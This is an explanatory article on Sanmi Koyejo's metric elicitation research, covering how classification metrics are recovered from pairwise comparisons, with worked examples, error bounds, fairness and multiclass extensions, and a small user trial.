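# Sanmi Koyejo's metric elicitation research and the measurement science of machine learning

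## Why the choice of metric decides which classifier is better

Metric elicitation is a method for recovering the rule a person uses to judge a classifier. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as scans into "cancer" or "no cancer" and emails into "spam" or "not spam". A performance metric is a rule that turns a classifier's results into one score, which developers use to train and compare classifiers. To elicit a metric, a researcher shows an expert pairs of classifiers, asks which one in each pair is better, and infers the expert's metric from the answers. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) formalized this problem for classifiers with two classes in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*.

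Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on that paper at the University of Illinois, now leads the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research group (STAIR). Koyejo's *Bio* describes the group's aim as building "measurement-theoretic foundations" for trustworthy AI. STAIR's *Research Topics* (2025) lists metric elicitation under earlier foundational work and puts the science of evaluating AI systems first among the current themes.

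### The confusion matrix and the scores built on it

With two classes, practitioners call one positive, usually the one they are looking for. Each case then has one of four outcomes. In a screening programme, an ill patient is a true positive (TP) if the classifier flags them and a false negative (FN) if it misses them. A healthy patient is a false positive (FP) if the classifier flags them and a true negative (TN) if it clears them. The confusion matrix is a two-by-two table showing the share of all cases with each outcome, so its entries add up to one.

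Accuracy is TP + TN, the share of cases that the classifier gets right. It weights all errors equally, so it is a poor measure when one class is rare, as in diagnosis or fraud detection. In these settings, a classifier that always predicts "no" will be right nearly every time.

The F-measure, a common choice in document search, leaves true negatives out. It combines precision (the share of flagged cases that really are positive) with recall (the share of positive cases that the classifier flags). The standard version is

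F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and a more general version has a parameter β that makes recall count for more as it grows:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP).

Weighted accuracy, w₁TP + w₂TN, is like accuracy but gives true positives and true negatives different weights. Both are linear metrics, meaning weighted sums of the entries of the confusion matrix. The F-measure divides one such sum by another, so it is a linear-fractional metric.

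### Two classifiers and a thousand patients

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. Classifier A finds 60 of the ill patients and clears 880 of the 900 healthy ones. Classifier B finds 90 of the ill patients and clears 800 of the healthy ones. B finds 30 more ill patients than A but raises 80 more false alarms.

| Metric | A | B | "Everyone is healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 89% | 90% |
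| F1 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0 |
| F2 (β = 2) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Weighted accuracy, 7 to 1 | 0.163 | 0.179 | 0.113 |

Each row scores the same classifiers with a different metric. A wins on accuracy and F1. B wins on F2 and on a weighted accuracy that counts a true positive seven times as much as a true negative (weights of 7/8 and 1/8). The classifier in the last column labels every patient healthy, so it detects no illness, yet its accuracy is higher than B's.

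For linear metrics, we can calculate exactly where the ranking flips. If one true positive is worth w true negatives, A scores 60w + 880 and B scores 90w + 800, so B scores higher when w is above 80/30, or about 2.7. A hospital that would accept at most two false alarms to catch one more illness should therefore choose A, while one that would accept up to seven should choose B.

A figure like seven can combine several judgements. Suppose a doctor values finding an illness at +2, missing one at −5, a false alarm at −1 and clearing a healthy patient at 0. The number of ill patients doesn't depend on the classifier, so each extra true positive means one fewer false negative, a gain of 2 + 5 = 7. Each extra true negative means one fewer false positive, a gain of 1. Hiranandani and colleagues use this step to reduce the four weights of a linear metric to two. Multiplying both weights by the same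 positive number doesn't change how the metric ranks classifiers, so for a doctor who prefers right answers to wrong ones, the ranking depends only on the exchange rate between the two weights, here seven to one.

That rate also determines the best classifier. Many models estimate the probability that a case is positive, and a threshold classifier labels the case positive when the estimate passes a cut-off. If a patient has probability p of being ill, flagging the patient scores 7p on average and clearing the patient scores 1 − p, so flagging scores higher once p passes 1/8. In general the cut-off is w₂/(w₁ + w₂), which gives 1/2 for plain accuracy. A and B could therefore be one model with two different cut-offs. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the slides for a textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Koyejo, also equates learning a linear metric with learning the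 best threshold.

How to weigh false positives against false negatives depends on the use. In cancer diagnosis, a false negative can lead to a death. In predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, a false positive can keep someone behind bars unjustly, as Koyejo points out to students in *Model-Based Preference Optimization*. False positives also do harm in spam filtering. In the talk slides *How effective is your classifier*, Koyejo describes a filter with 95% accuracy whose users complain that it labels most of their real mail as spam, at a time when about 90% of all email is spam. At those rates, 1,000 emails include 100 real ones, and the filter makes 50 errors. If all 50 errors fall on real mail, users lose half of it despite the filter's 95% accuracy.

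Besides the spam filter, which is a teaching example, the slides cite a 2010 study in which Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin compared recommender systems. They found that improvements in root-mean-square error, the metric of the Netflix Prize competition, often did not improve the short list of top recommendations that a user sees. When methods were judged on that list, a naive one that gave everyone the same recommendations beat some common approaches and came close to the sophisticated ones.

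### From optimising a metric to choosing one

Koyejo divides the subject into two questions. How can a developer build a classifier that scores well on a complicated metric? And which metric should a developer use for a new problem? Koyejo's research addressed them in that order.

With a linear metric the first question is nearly trivial, because the developer can weigh up each patient separately, as above. F1 does not allow this because it is not an average over cases, so what one patient adds to the score depends on how the classifier did on all the others. Koyejo's own paper credits earlier researchers with the form of the best classifier for F1, and its contribution was to show that this result was no coincidence. TWIML's *Metric Elicitation and Robust Distributed Learning with Sanmi Koyejo* (2020), the written summary of a podcast interview, therefore slightly overstates the case when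 it says that nobody had a good understanding of how to build a system specifically for the F-measure before Koyejo took up the problem.

In their 2014 paper *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues considered every metric that is a ratio of two weighted sums of the confusion-matrix entries. They proved, under a mild condition on the distribution of the data, that the best classifier for any such metric just compares the probability of the positive class with a cut-off. The cut-off changes with the metric, and in some cases so does the side of it that is labelled positive. For accuracy the cut-off is 1/2. For F1 it is half of the best F1 that any classifier can reach on the data, so if the best possible score is 0.70, the classifier should flag every case with a probability above 0.35.

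The half comes from the formula for F1, which divides twice the number of true positives by the number of flagged cases plus the number of positive cases. Flagging one more patient, who is ill with probability p, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so the ratio goes up only if p is more than half the current F1. The same theorem shows why nobody should optimise recall or precision alone. For recall the cut-off is zero, so the best classifier flags everyone. For precision the cut-off is the best achievable precision, so the classifier flags only the cases most likely to be positive.

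The F1 rule can't be applied directly because its cut-off depends on the best achievable score, which nobody knows in advance. Koyejo and colleagues therefore search for the cut-off, using either of two algorithms. The first estimates probabilities on one half of the training data and picks the cut-off that scores highest on the other half. The second trains a classifier for each candidate cut-off, varying the penalties for the two kinds of error, and keeps the one that scores best on the metric. They proved both algorithms consistent, meaning that the resulting classifier's score converges on the best possible score as the data grow. For the first algorithm, this requires the probability estimates to converge on the true probabilities. To check the theorem's predicted cut-offs, they compared all 1,024 classifiers for a toy problem with ten possible inputs. The best classifier matched the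 prediction for each of the four metrics they plotted.

*Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) also starts from a consistency requirement on the loss function, the quantity that a model minimises in training. As this loss approaches its minimum, the loss that the developer cares about must approach its own minimum too.

In 2020 Koyejo told TWIML that the methods had gone from optimising weighted sums to ratios and then to almost any function of the confusion matrix. This success led people to ask which metric they should choose, so Koyejo turned to that question next. Developers have little reason to worry about which metric is right until they can optimise something other than accuracy.

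The field offered little guidance on how to choose a metric. Koyejo sums up the academic advice as "use the standard metric in your application area." He sums up the industrial advice as hiring a consultant or an economist, who will run user surveys and A/B tests (experiments that show two versions of a product to different groups of users). Caltech's announcement of Koyejo's 2020 talk, *Algorithms for Eliciting Machine Learning Metrics*, presents elicitation as the formal alternative, in which the metric comes from an expert or a panel of experts.

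Eliciting a doctor's metric is more useful than only asking which classifier the doctor prefers because, as Koyejo told TWIML, values carry over to new data and new models. Koyejo compared metric elicitation with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's goals from behaviour. Koyejo sees that field as more concerned with copying the behaviour, while metric elicitation tries to get the underlying values right. The patient example shows the advantage for linear metrics. A doctor's preference for B only settles a choice between two classifiers at one hospital, whereas an exchange rate of seven to one sets the cut-off at 1/8 for any hospital where the same errors have the same consequences, however common the illness is there.

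### Why the method asks for comparisons

The exchange rate has to account for the price of treatment, its side effects and the harm of delay, and few doctors would have such a number ready if asked. More generally, Hiranandani and colleagues say that people are often inaccurate when they state preferences in absolute terms. Koyejo likewise says that experts answer more accurately when they compare two options than when they put a value on one. The claim is plausible, but the 2019 paper takes it from earlier research on how algorithms should query people and does not test it on doctors or anyone else.

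Comparing two classifiers requires less of a doctor than stating the exchange rate, and the answer still limits what the rate can be. If a doctor with a linear metric prefers B to A, the rate must be above 2.7, and if the doctor prefers A, it must be below. Comparing more pairs can narrow the range. This inference assumes that the doctor cares only about the confusion matrix. A doctor who prefers A because its reasoning is easier to follow would give a misleading answer, and Hiranandani and colleagues explicitly exclude metrics that depend on interpretability or model complexity from their scope.

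The idea of inferring values from choices comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains the principle through shopping. If a consumer buys one basket of goods when another basket cost the same or less, the consumer has revealed a preference for the first. To be consistent, the same consumer should not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion, a condition Samuelson included in his theory. Later economists, including Hal Varian, developed ways to check whether a finite record of prices and purchases is consistent with a single utility function, which gives every basket a score just as a performance metric gives every classifier a score.

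According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuelson originally wanted to define preferences through choice alone, with no reference to mental states, and economists have largely not followed this proposal. Metric elicitation does not follow it either. Hiranandani and colleagues write of a practitioner's "innate" rewards and costs, which exist before the questions that uncover them. The mathematics assumes that people have such settled values for classification errors, but whether they do is an empirical question.

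The economists' techniques do not carry over directly, because they rely on purchases at posted prices and a doctor who compares classifiers buys nothing. Economists use prices to work out which other baskets a shopper could have afforded, and so what the shopper turned down. In metric elicitation, the questioner presents both options and needs no price to know which one the person rejected. The data limit which options the questioner can honestly offer. If the symptoms of ill and healthy patients overlap, no classifier can find all 100 ill patients and clear all 900 healthy ones. The comparisons have to stay inside the feasible set, which is the set of all confusion matrices that some classifier can achieve on the given data. Hiranandani and colleagues had to work out the shape of that set before they could decide which questions to ask.

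## How comparing pairs of classifiers reveals a metric

In the formal version of the problem, an oracle answers questions using a performance metric φ that the questioner does not know. The oracle can be one expert, a group of experts or a whole population of users, as Hiranandani notes in the doctoral thesis *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021). A pairwise query presents two confusion matrices, C and C′, and the oracle answers 1 if φ(C) is greater than φ(C′) and 0 otherwise. The questioner tries to find a metric that differs from φ by less than a chosen tolerance, using as few queries as possible.

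### The set of achievable results

The share of positive cases, ζ, is fixed, so TP and TN determine the other two entries of the confusion matrix: FN = ζ − TP and FP = 1 − ζ − TN. Every classifier is therefore a point with true positives on one axis and true negatives on the other. In the example with 1,000 patients, classifier A is at (60, 880) and B is at (90, 800). Flagging everyone gives (100, 0) and flagging no one gives (0, 900).

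If the hospital tosses a fair coin for each patient and uses A on heads and B on tails, on average it finds 75 ill patients and clears 840 healthy ones, the midpoint between A and B. By biasing the coin, it can reach any other point on the line segment between them. The feasible set therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, which makes it convex.

The size of the set depends on the data. If the two classes separate perfectly, the set fills the rectangle, including the perfect result (100, 900). If the symptoms carry no information, it shrinks to the line between flagging everyone and flagging no one. Between these extremes, it is shaped like a lens. Threshold classifiers form the upper boundary, because the best way to flag 200 patients is to pick the 200 with the highest probability of illness.

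Only the ratio between a linear metric's two weights matters, so Hiranandani and colleagues describe the metric with a single angle, θ. They write m₁₁, the weight on true positives, as cos θ and m₀₀, the weight on true negatives, as sin θ. At 0° only true positives count, at 90° only true negatives count, and at 45° both count equally, which is accuracy. The doctor who values one true positive as much as seven true negatives has an angle of 8.1°.

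Points with equal scores on a linear metric lie on a straight line. If we slide this line towards higher scores, the last point of the feasible set it touches is the best achievable confusion matrix. The threshold classifier with the cut-off given earlier, now written m₀₀/(m₁₁ + m₀₀), has this confusion matrix.

The oracle's favourite point on the boundary reveals the metric only if each angle between 0° and 90° has its own point. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that this condition holds if the share of cases with a probability above t falls continuously and strictly as t rises. If many cases had the same probability, the boundary would have a flat edge, and all points on that edge would be equally good for one metric. If no case had a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the boundary would have an extra corner, and every metric with a cut-off in that gap would have the same best classifier.

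### Halving the range of angles

As the angle goes from 0° to 90°, the corresponding classifier moves along the upper boundary from flagging everyone to flagging no one. The oracle's score rises to a single peak and then falls, because the set is convex and the metric rewards both kinds of correct answer. The questioner can find the peak as follows:

1. Divide the current range of angles into four equal parts, which gives five angles including the ends.
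2. Compute the best classifier for each angle and its confusion matrix.
3. Ask the oracle to compare each confusion matrix with the next one, which takes four queries.
4. Keep the half of the range around the preferred angle, or next to it if it is at an end. Repeat until the range is no wider than the tolerance ε.

Hiranandani and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which each case has one feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and is positive with probability 1/(1 + e⁵ˣ). Half of the cases are positive. One of their test metrics has the weights (0.64, 0.77), which is an angle of 50°. A true negative then counts for 1.19 true positives, and the best cut-off is 0.54. We can calculate the five classifiers in the first round exactly:

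| Angle | Cut-off | TP per 1,000 | TN per 1,000 | Oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0.321 |
| 22.5° | 0.29 | 466 | 378 | 0.589 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 431 | 431 | 0.608 |
| 67.5° | 0.71 | 378 | 466 | 0.600 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 500 | 0.383 |

The questioner sees only which of two neighbours the oracle prefers, not the values in the last column. In the first round the oracle prefers 45° to both of its neighbours, so the range becomes 22.5° to 67.5°. In the second round it prefers 45° again, which narrows the range to 33.75° to 56.25°. In the third it prefers 50.6°, which leaves 45° to 56.25°. Four more rounds narrow the range to between 49.6° and 50.3°, within the tolerance of 0.02 radians (1.15°). The result is 49.9°, or weights of (0.64, 0.77), which matches the published result. The seven rounds take 28 queries.

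### Near ties and the square root

Most of the later queries compare classifiers that the oracle values almost equally. The classifiers for 45°, 50° and 56.25° score 0.6077, 0.6082 and 0.6074 on the oracle's metric. In the second round, the oracle chooses between 431 true positives with 431 true negatives and 409 true positives with 449 true negatives. The second option has about 22 fewer true positives and about 18 more true negatives, and this oracle values those 18 true negatives only slightly less than the 22 true positives.

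Hiranandani and colleagues allow for such mistakes in their model of feedback noise, where the oracle may answer wrongly when two scores differ by less than ε_Ω and otherwise answers correctly. Some mistakes do no harm. For example, a wrong answer to the second-round query above would leave the range 45° to 67.5°, which still contains 50°. In the fifth round, however, the oracle compares 50.6° with 52.0°, whose scores differ by less than 0.0001. A wrong answer there would discard everything below 50.6°, and the search would end about a degree too high.

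Because the peak is flat, an oracle that cannot detect losses below ε_Ω can leave an error in the angle proportional to the square root of ε_Ω. Moving the cut-off away from its best value changes the labels of the cases in between. Moving it twice as far changes about twice as many labels, and the average loss per changed label also doubles, because these cases are further from the point where both labels are equally good. The total loss therefore grows with the square of the distance. In the example, the loss is about 0.0005 for an error of 5° and more than 0.002 for an error of 10°.

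An oracle that confuses scores less than 0.01 apart could get any comparison between about 29° and 69° wrong. A true negative is worth 0.6 true positives at 29° and 2.6 at 69°.

For linear metrics, Hiranandani and colleagues proved that each recovered weight is off by at most

√2·ε + (2/k₀)·√(2k₁ε_Ω).

The constants k₀ and k₁ limit the share of cases near the best cut-off. Within a small distance ν on either side of it, that share must be at least k₀ν and at most k₁ν. In the synthetic data both constants are about 0.4, so noise of 0.0005 adds about 0.10 to the bound. More rounds shrink the first term but not the second, so beyond a certain point extra queries don't improve the guarantee.

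The square root comes from comparing neighbouring classifiers near the peak. With a linear metric, a questioner could also compare classifiers that are far apart. For example, flagging everyone scores 0.321 and flagging no one scores 0.383, a gap of 0.06, and the oracle's preference for flagging no one shows that the angle is above 45°. The 2019 search never uses this pair, but it has the advantage of also finding the peak for nonlinear metrics.

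The noise model assumes that the oracle never makes careless mistakes on easy queries. *Noisy Search with Comparative Feedback* (2012) describes other models, including one in which the user errs with a fixed probability on every query. If that probability is 10%, the minimum number of queries for a binary search rises by a factor of about 1.9. The 2019 search makes each query once and cannot recover a discarded half. If the oracle in the example carelessly chose 22.5° over 45° in the first round, the search could never return to angles above 45°. According to the Stanford slides, the method works with probabilistic answers, but the 2019 theorems do not cover that case.

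### How many queries the search needs

Halving the tolerance adds one round of four queries. A tolerance of 0.002 radians, ten times finer than in the example, takes 40 queries instead of 28. The query complexity is O(log 1/ε), meaning that the number of queries grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ε.

Hiranandani and colleagues also proved that no method based on pairwise comparisons can improve on this rate of growth. The reason is that one yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities that remain. If the 90° range is divided into 79 slots of at most 0.02 radians, any method needs at least seven answers in the worst case to find the right slot. The search uses 28, so it is optimal in its rate of growth but not in its exact number of queries, although Hiranandani and colleagues promise the "least possible number" in their introduction.

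These results assume that the questioner knows the true confusion matrices, but in practice they have to be estimated from data, along with the probability that each case is positive. Hiranandani and colleagues treat the resulting errors as another source of noise. With 10,000 cases, the estimated share of true positives has less than a 0.1% chance of being off by 0.02 or more. The researchers assume that the estimated probabilities converge on the true ones as the data grow, and show that the error in the best classifier's confusion matrix is at most proportional to the largest error in these probabilities.

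### Metrics that are ratios

Linear-fractional metrics such as the F-measure have the form

φ = (p₁₁TP + p₀₀TN) / (q₁₁TP + q₀₀TN + q₀).

Points with equal scores still lie on a straight line, because setting the ratio equal to a constant gives a linear equation. The same search therefore finds the oracle's best point and the line that touches the feasible set there. But many ratios share that line, so one search is not enough to tell them apart.

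Hiranandani and colleagues add a second search, for the oracle's worst point, along the lower boundary, where classifiers flag the cases least likely to be positive. Each search yields a system of equations for the coefficients that leaves one unknown, p₁₁. Without querying the oracle again, they try values of p₁₁ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one for which the metrics from the two systems come closest to being proportional on 2,000 confusion matrices.

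At the tolerance they used, 0.05 radians, the two searches take 40 queries in total. Half of these would require a doctor to choose between classifiers that no hospital would use.

### Tests with simulated oracles

The 2019 tests used only simulated oracles. Hiranandani and colleagues chose a metric, computed the oracle's answers from it and checked whether the search recovered that metric. On the synthetic data, the search recovered all eight linear metrics they list, with each weight within 0.01 of the true value.

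They then used two real datasets, one of 569 breast tumour samples and the other, MAGIC, of 19,020 telescope recordings. They fitted a logistic regression to one part of each dataset to estimate the probabilities and computed confusion matrices on the other part. They tried to recover 28 linear metrics, half of which reward correct answers and half errors. The table gives the share of metrics that the search failed to recover within the tolerance. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps the regression's coefficients small.

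| Dataset and regularisation | Tolerance 0.02 radians | 0.05 radians | 0.08 radians | 0.11 radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, stronger | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| MAGIC, weaker | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Breast Cancer, stronger | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Breast Cancer, weaker | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The failures at small tolerances come from the limited data. A finite sample allows only a finite number of different cut-offs, so the boundary has corners, and the search gets stuck at the nearest achievable confusion matrix. Hiranandani and colleagues conclude that elicitation improves with larger datasets. This agrees with their theory, but two datasets are weak evidence, since they also differ in other ways, such as how cleanly their classes separate.

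A tolerance of 0.11 radians can also allow large errors in how a metric weighs true positives against true negatives. The tested metrics that reward correct answers had angles from 10° to 75°. At 10°, a true positive is worth 5.7 true negatives, but a recovered angle within 0.11 radians of that could put the ratio anywhere from 3.4 to 15.5. A hospital's cut-off could then fall anywhere from 0.23 to 0.06.

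The results for linear-fractional metrics are harder to interpret. For F1, Hiranandani and colleagues take the numerator as known, so a single search should be enough. On the synthetic data the denominator should be 0.5TP − 0.5TN + 0.5, but the method gave 0.25TP − 0.75TN + 0.75. Putting the exact best point for F1 into the paper's equations gives the same wrong coefficients, so inaccurate searching does not explain the difference. The equations fix the scale of the coefficients twice, first by setting the length of the weight vector to one and then by making the numerator weights add up to one. The recovered metric has the same best classifier as F1 on these data, but it is not a multiple of F1, since its score is 94% of F1 for the best classifier and 86% for one that flags everyone.

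On MAGIC, some coefficients were much further off. One metric had numerator weights of 0.60 for true positives and 0.40 for true negatives, but the method returned 0.16 and 0.84. The recovered scores still stayed roughly proportional to the true ones. Across threshold classifiers, the ratio between the two scores had a standard deviation between 0.004 and 0.09 for the six metrics tested. The recovered metric's best point differed from the true metric's in two of the six cases. Hiranandani and colleagues include only two of the six metrics in the main text of the conference version, and the best points coincide for both.

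A recovered ratio can therefore have the wrong weights and still be good enough to choose a cut-off on the data used to elicit it. That weakens the case for reusing the metric elsewhere, because the wrong weights may lead to a different cut-off on new data than the correct ones would. The linear tests are more encouraging, but they only show that the search works for an oracle with a linear metric and no feedback noise, so they do not test the part of the error bound that depends on noise.

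They also leave open whether people can answer such queries. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, object that abstract and possibly unrealistic matrices are hard for non-experts to compare. They use a similar search for classifiers that may return several candidate classes, to find how much vagueness a user will accept in exchange for fewer errors. Each query shows real cases with both classifiers' predictions instead of matrices, and the cases are chosen so that the answer roughly halves the remaining range. Between 4 and 12 cases per query were enough on six datasets, but their user was simulated too. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, had already pointed out that the method assumes people find statistics such as confusion matrices easiest to compare.

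## Many classes, fairness and a trial with real users

A model that sorts patients into "pneumonia", "flu" and "cold" has a confusion matrix with nine entries, three for correct diagnoses and six for errors. A model with k classes can make k² − k kinds of error, and a single angle cannot describe the trade-offs between them. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues proposed two methods for this problem in *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation* (2019).

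### Searching with more than two classes

The method that needs fewer questions applies when the metric counts only correct diagnoses. Such a metric has one weight per class, and the questioner needs k − 1 ratios between the weights. To find the ratio between pneumonia and flu, the questioner shows only classifiers that never predict "cold". Their feasible set is lens-shaped, as in the two-class problem, so the two-class search works unchanged. Another search, with classifiers that never predict "flu", gives the ratio between pneumonia and cold. In one test the simulated oracle had the weights 0.21, 0.59 and 0.20, and the two searches recovered 0.21, 0.60 and 0.20 with 56 questions. A human oracle would face strange questions, since in half of them both classifiers misdiagnose every patient with a cold.

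A doctor may also care about the kind of error, since mistaking pneumonia for a cold may be worse than mistaking it for flu. Each kind of error then has its own weight, which makes six weights for three classes and twelve for four, and the feasible set can have flat faces. Suppose a doctor treats flu and colds the same way and doesn't mind if the model confuses them. Classifiers that differ only in how they divide patients between "flu" and "cold" then get the same score, so there is no single best point for a search to find.

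Hiranandani and colleagues avoid the flat faces by taking their queries from a sphere inside the feasible set. At its centre is a classifier that guesses each class with equal probability. Every set of weights has its own best point on the sphere, in the direction of the weights from the centre. Five angles describe a direction in six dimensions. The search varies one angle at a time, repeatedly halving its range with the usual four comparisons each time, and then moves on to the next. Two cycles through the angles were enough for a tolerance of 0.01. This took 320 queries for three classes and 704 for four, and in the four examples they print, every recovered weight is within 0.01 of the true one.

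The drawback is that the questions concern classifiers scattered around random guessing. If the sphere is small, the options are also hard to tell apart. The part of the error bound that comes from feedback noise doubles when the radius shrinks to a quarter of its original length.

On real data, the researchers tested only the method that needs fewer queries. With 78,823 examples in three classes, it recovered every weight of all 100 random metrics to within 0.12. That tolerance is loose, because three weights that add up to one average 0.33.

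### Weights for differences between groups

A classifier can also work better for some groups of people than for others. Researchers have proposed many fairness metrics, and Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, note that common ones often contradict each other. They therefore elicit the fairness metric as well. Their metric is a cost, so lower is better:

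cost = (1 − λ) × (weighted error rates) + λ × (weighted differences in error rates between groups).

An error rate here is the share of cases in one true class that the classifier assigns to a particular wrong class. The differences are absolute values, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the importance of fairness.

For example, suppose classifier A misses 10% of ill men and 20% of ill women, while classifier B misses 17% of both. If half of the ill patients are women and only missed illnesses count, A's loss is 0.15(1 − λ) + 0.10λ and B's is 0.17(1 − λ). A misses fewer patients overall, but B is better for anyone who gives the gap between men and women a weight λ above 1/6.

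The method finds the three parts of the metric in turn:

1. **Error weights.** The questioner shows only classifiers with the same error rates for every group. The differences are zero, so the linear search finds the error weights.
2. **Group weights.** An absolute value is not linear where the difference changes sign. The questioner avoids this by giving one group a classifier that predicts the same class for everyone. Its error rates are all 0 or 1, so the sign of each difference is known in advance. With two groups, two linear searches then give the weights.
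3. **Trade-off.** Every group but one gets random guesses. For each candidate λ, the questioner uses the weights already found to compute the best classifier for the remaining group. The oracle compares these classifiers, and a binary search narrows down λ.

The second step can require an ethicist to compare two systems that both label every woman ill and differ only in how they label men.

At a tolerance of 0.001, the paper's formulas give about 570 queries for two classes and two groups, and about 6,200 for three classes and three groups. Hiranandani and colleagues also ranked 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets, and the elicited metrics gave almost exactly the same order as the simulated oracles. When the researchers elicited only some parts of a metric and used default weights for the rest, the rankings matched less closely.

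### Metrics with squared terms

With absolute differences, a gap of 20 percentage points is twice as bad as a gap of 10. Someone who thinks large gaps are disproportionately unfair may prefer squared differences, which make the larger gap four times as bad. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2020; final version 2022) introduced a method for eliciting such metrics.

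A curved metric is nearly linear within a small region, so their method uses a linear search there to find the local ratio between the classes' weights. Suppose an improvement in either of two classes counts equally near random guessing, but once the model is better at class 1, further improvement there counts only 0.8 times as much as improvement in class 2. The change in the ratio from 1 to 0.8 shows how the metric curves. With k classes, k + 2 local searches provide enough ratios to solve for all the coefficients.

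The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of unknown coefficients, apart from a logarithmic factor, and Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method based on pairwise queries can do substantially better. The totals are still large. The table shows the number of queries at a tolerance of 0.01, with averages over 100 simulated oracles for the quadratic metrics.

| Metric | 3 classes | 4 classes |
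|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions only | 56 | 84 |
| A weight for every kind of error | 320 | 704 |
| Quadratic | 669 | 1,206 |
| Quadratic with fairness, 2 groups | 796 | 1,398 |
| Quadratic with fairness, 5 groups | 6,734 | 12,181 |

At ten seconds per answer, 796 queries take more than two hours and 12,181 take 34 hours. The researchers suggest reducing the number of unknowns, for instance by giving similar classes the same weight.

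Noise is also a bigger problem than in the two-class search. In a large region the metric curves too much, and in a small one the options are nearly equal. The noise part of the error bound is proportional to √(ϱ + ε_Ω/ϱ), where ϱ is the radius of the region and ε_Ω is the feedback noise. The best radius is √ε_Ω, which makes this part proportional to the fourth root of the noise. If the noise is 0.0001, its fourth root is 0.1, while the square root in the two-class bound is 0.01.

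The researchers compared rankings of real classifiers using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, the quadratic method scored 0.997 against the simulated oracle's ranking. The 2020 fairness method scored 0.961, and a standard metric that weights all errors and all group differences equally scored 0.376. The oracle's metric had exactly the form the quadratic method assumes, which favours it. The 2020 method assumed the wrong form and still came close, so on these data eliciting the weights mattered more than assuming the right form.

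### Ten people compare cancer tests

The main tests in all three papers used simulated oracles. In 2022, Ali and colleagues, including Hiranandani and Koyejo, published the first trial with people. The ten subjects were aged 25 to 28. Five reported no knowledge of healthcare, two reported some and three did not answer.

The subjects chose which of two cancer-diagnosis systems they would want their doctor to use. The systems applied different cut-offs to one logistic regression, which the researchers fitted to half of a dataset of 699 tumour samples and tested on the other half. Each query showed two confusion matrices as flow charts and bar charts, with numbers per 100 patients. The search stopped at a tolerance of 0.05 on the cut-off, which takes at most 20 comparisons. The subjects then compared 15 random pairs, without knowing that these were a check on the elicited metric.

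Six subjects valued a true positive as much as six or seven true negatives, two put the figure at about two, and two put it at 31. The tolerance matters most at the high end, where a result of 31 could mean anything from 20 to 63. The elicited metric matched at least 87% of the answers to the check questions for nine subjects and 73% for the tenth, or 136 of 150 answers in total. The quadratic paper's appendix reports the same trial, so it is not a second confirmation.

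These figures are hard to interpret because the trial had no baseline, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge, and much simpler rules might do as well. Suppose pairs of matrices were drawn at random, with the differences in true positives and true negatives equally likely to point in any direction. In half of the pairs, one matrix would be better on both counts, and any metric that rewards correct answers would pick it. The rule "prefer fewer missed cancers" would agree with a seven-to-one metric on about 95% of all pairs, and plain accuracy would agree with it on about 80%. The real check questions may not follow this pattern, but an agreement of 87% means little until someone compares it with such rules.

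The small dataset is another reason for caution. The 2019 search often failed to recover the metric on breast tumour data of similar size, even though its simulated oracle made no mistakes.

In interviews afterwards, every subject could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing matrices was easier than putting a number on the costs. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence for metric elicitation, because the method produces a number that people cannot state themselves. But the subjects may have had no precise ratio in mind, and the search would still have returned one. Several of their requests fit this second explanation. They wanted a description of the financial and emotional costs of each error before they started, and to see the share of cancers that each system detects.

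The researchers propose asking future subjects to guess the ratio and using the guess as a baseline. Repeating the questions a week later, or describing the results as "cancers found" instead of "cancers missed", would test more directly whether the ratio is stable.

### Inconsistent answers and decisions about cases

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of preferences in language models, notes that people's and models' judgments can both vary with context and framing. The study therefore varies the order of the options and records how often each is chosen, instead of treating a single answer as final.

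Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023), in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, also allow for inconsistency, but they ask a different kind of question. They cite psychological research suggesting that people find it harder to reason about preferences in the abstract than to decide particular cases. Their program therefore shows a doctor one patient at a time and asks for a diagnosis. If the doctor flags a patient with a 20% probability of being ill, their cut-off is probably below 20%.

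The program keeps a probability distribution over possible cut-offs and always picks a patient at the median. If the doctor never makes mistakes, each diagnosis halves the range, so five diagnoses narrow the cut-off as much as 20 comparisons did in the trial. If the doctor is right only 80% of the time, each diagnosis raises the probability that the cut-off lies in the half it points to from 50% to 80%. Later diagnoses can reverse this, whereas the 2019 search could never return to a half it had discarded.

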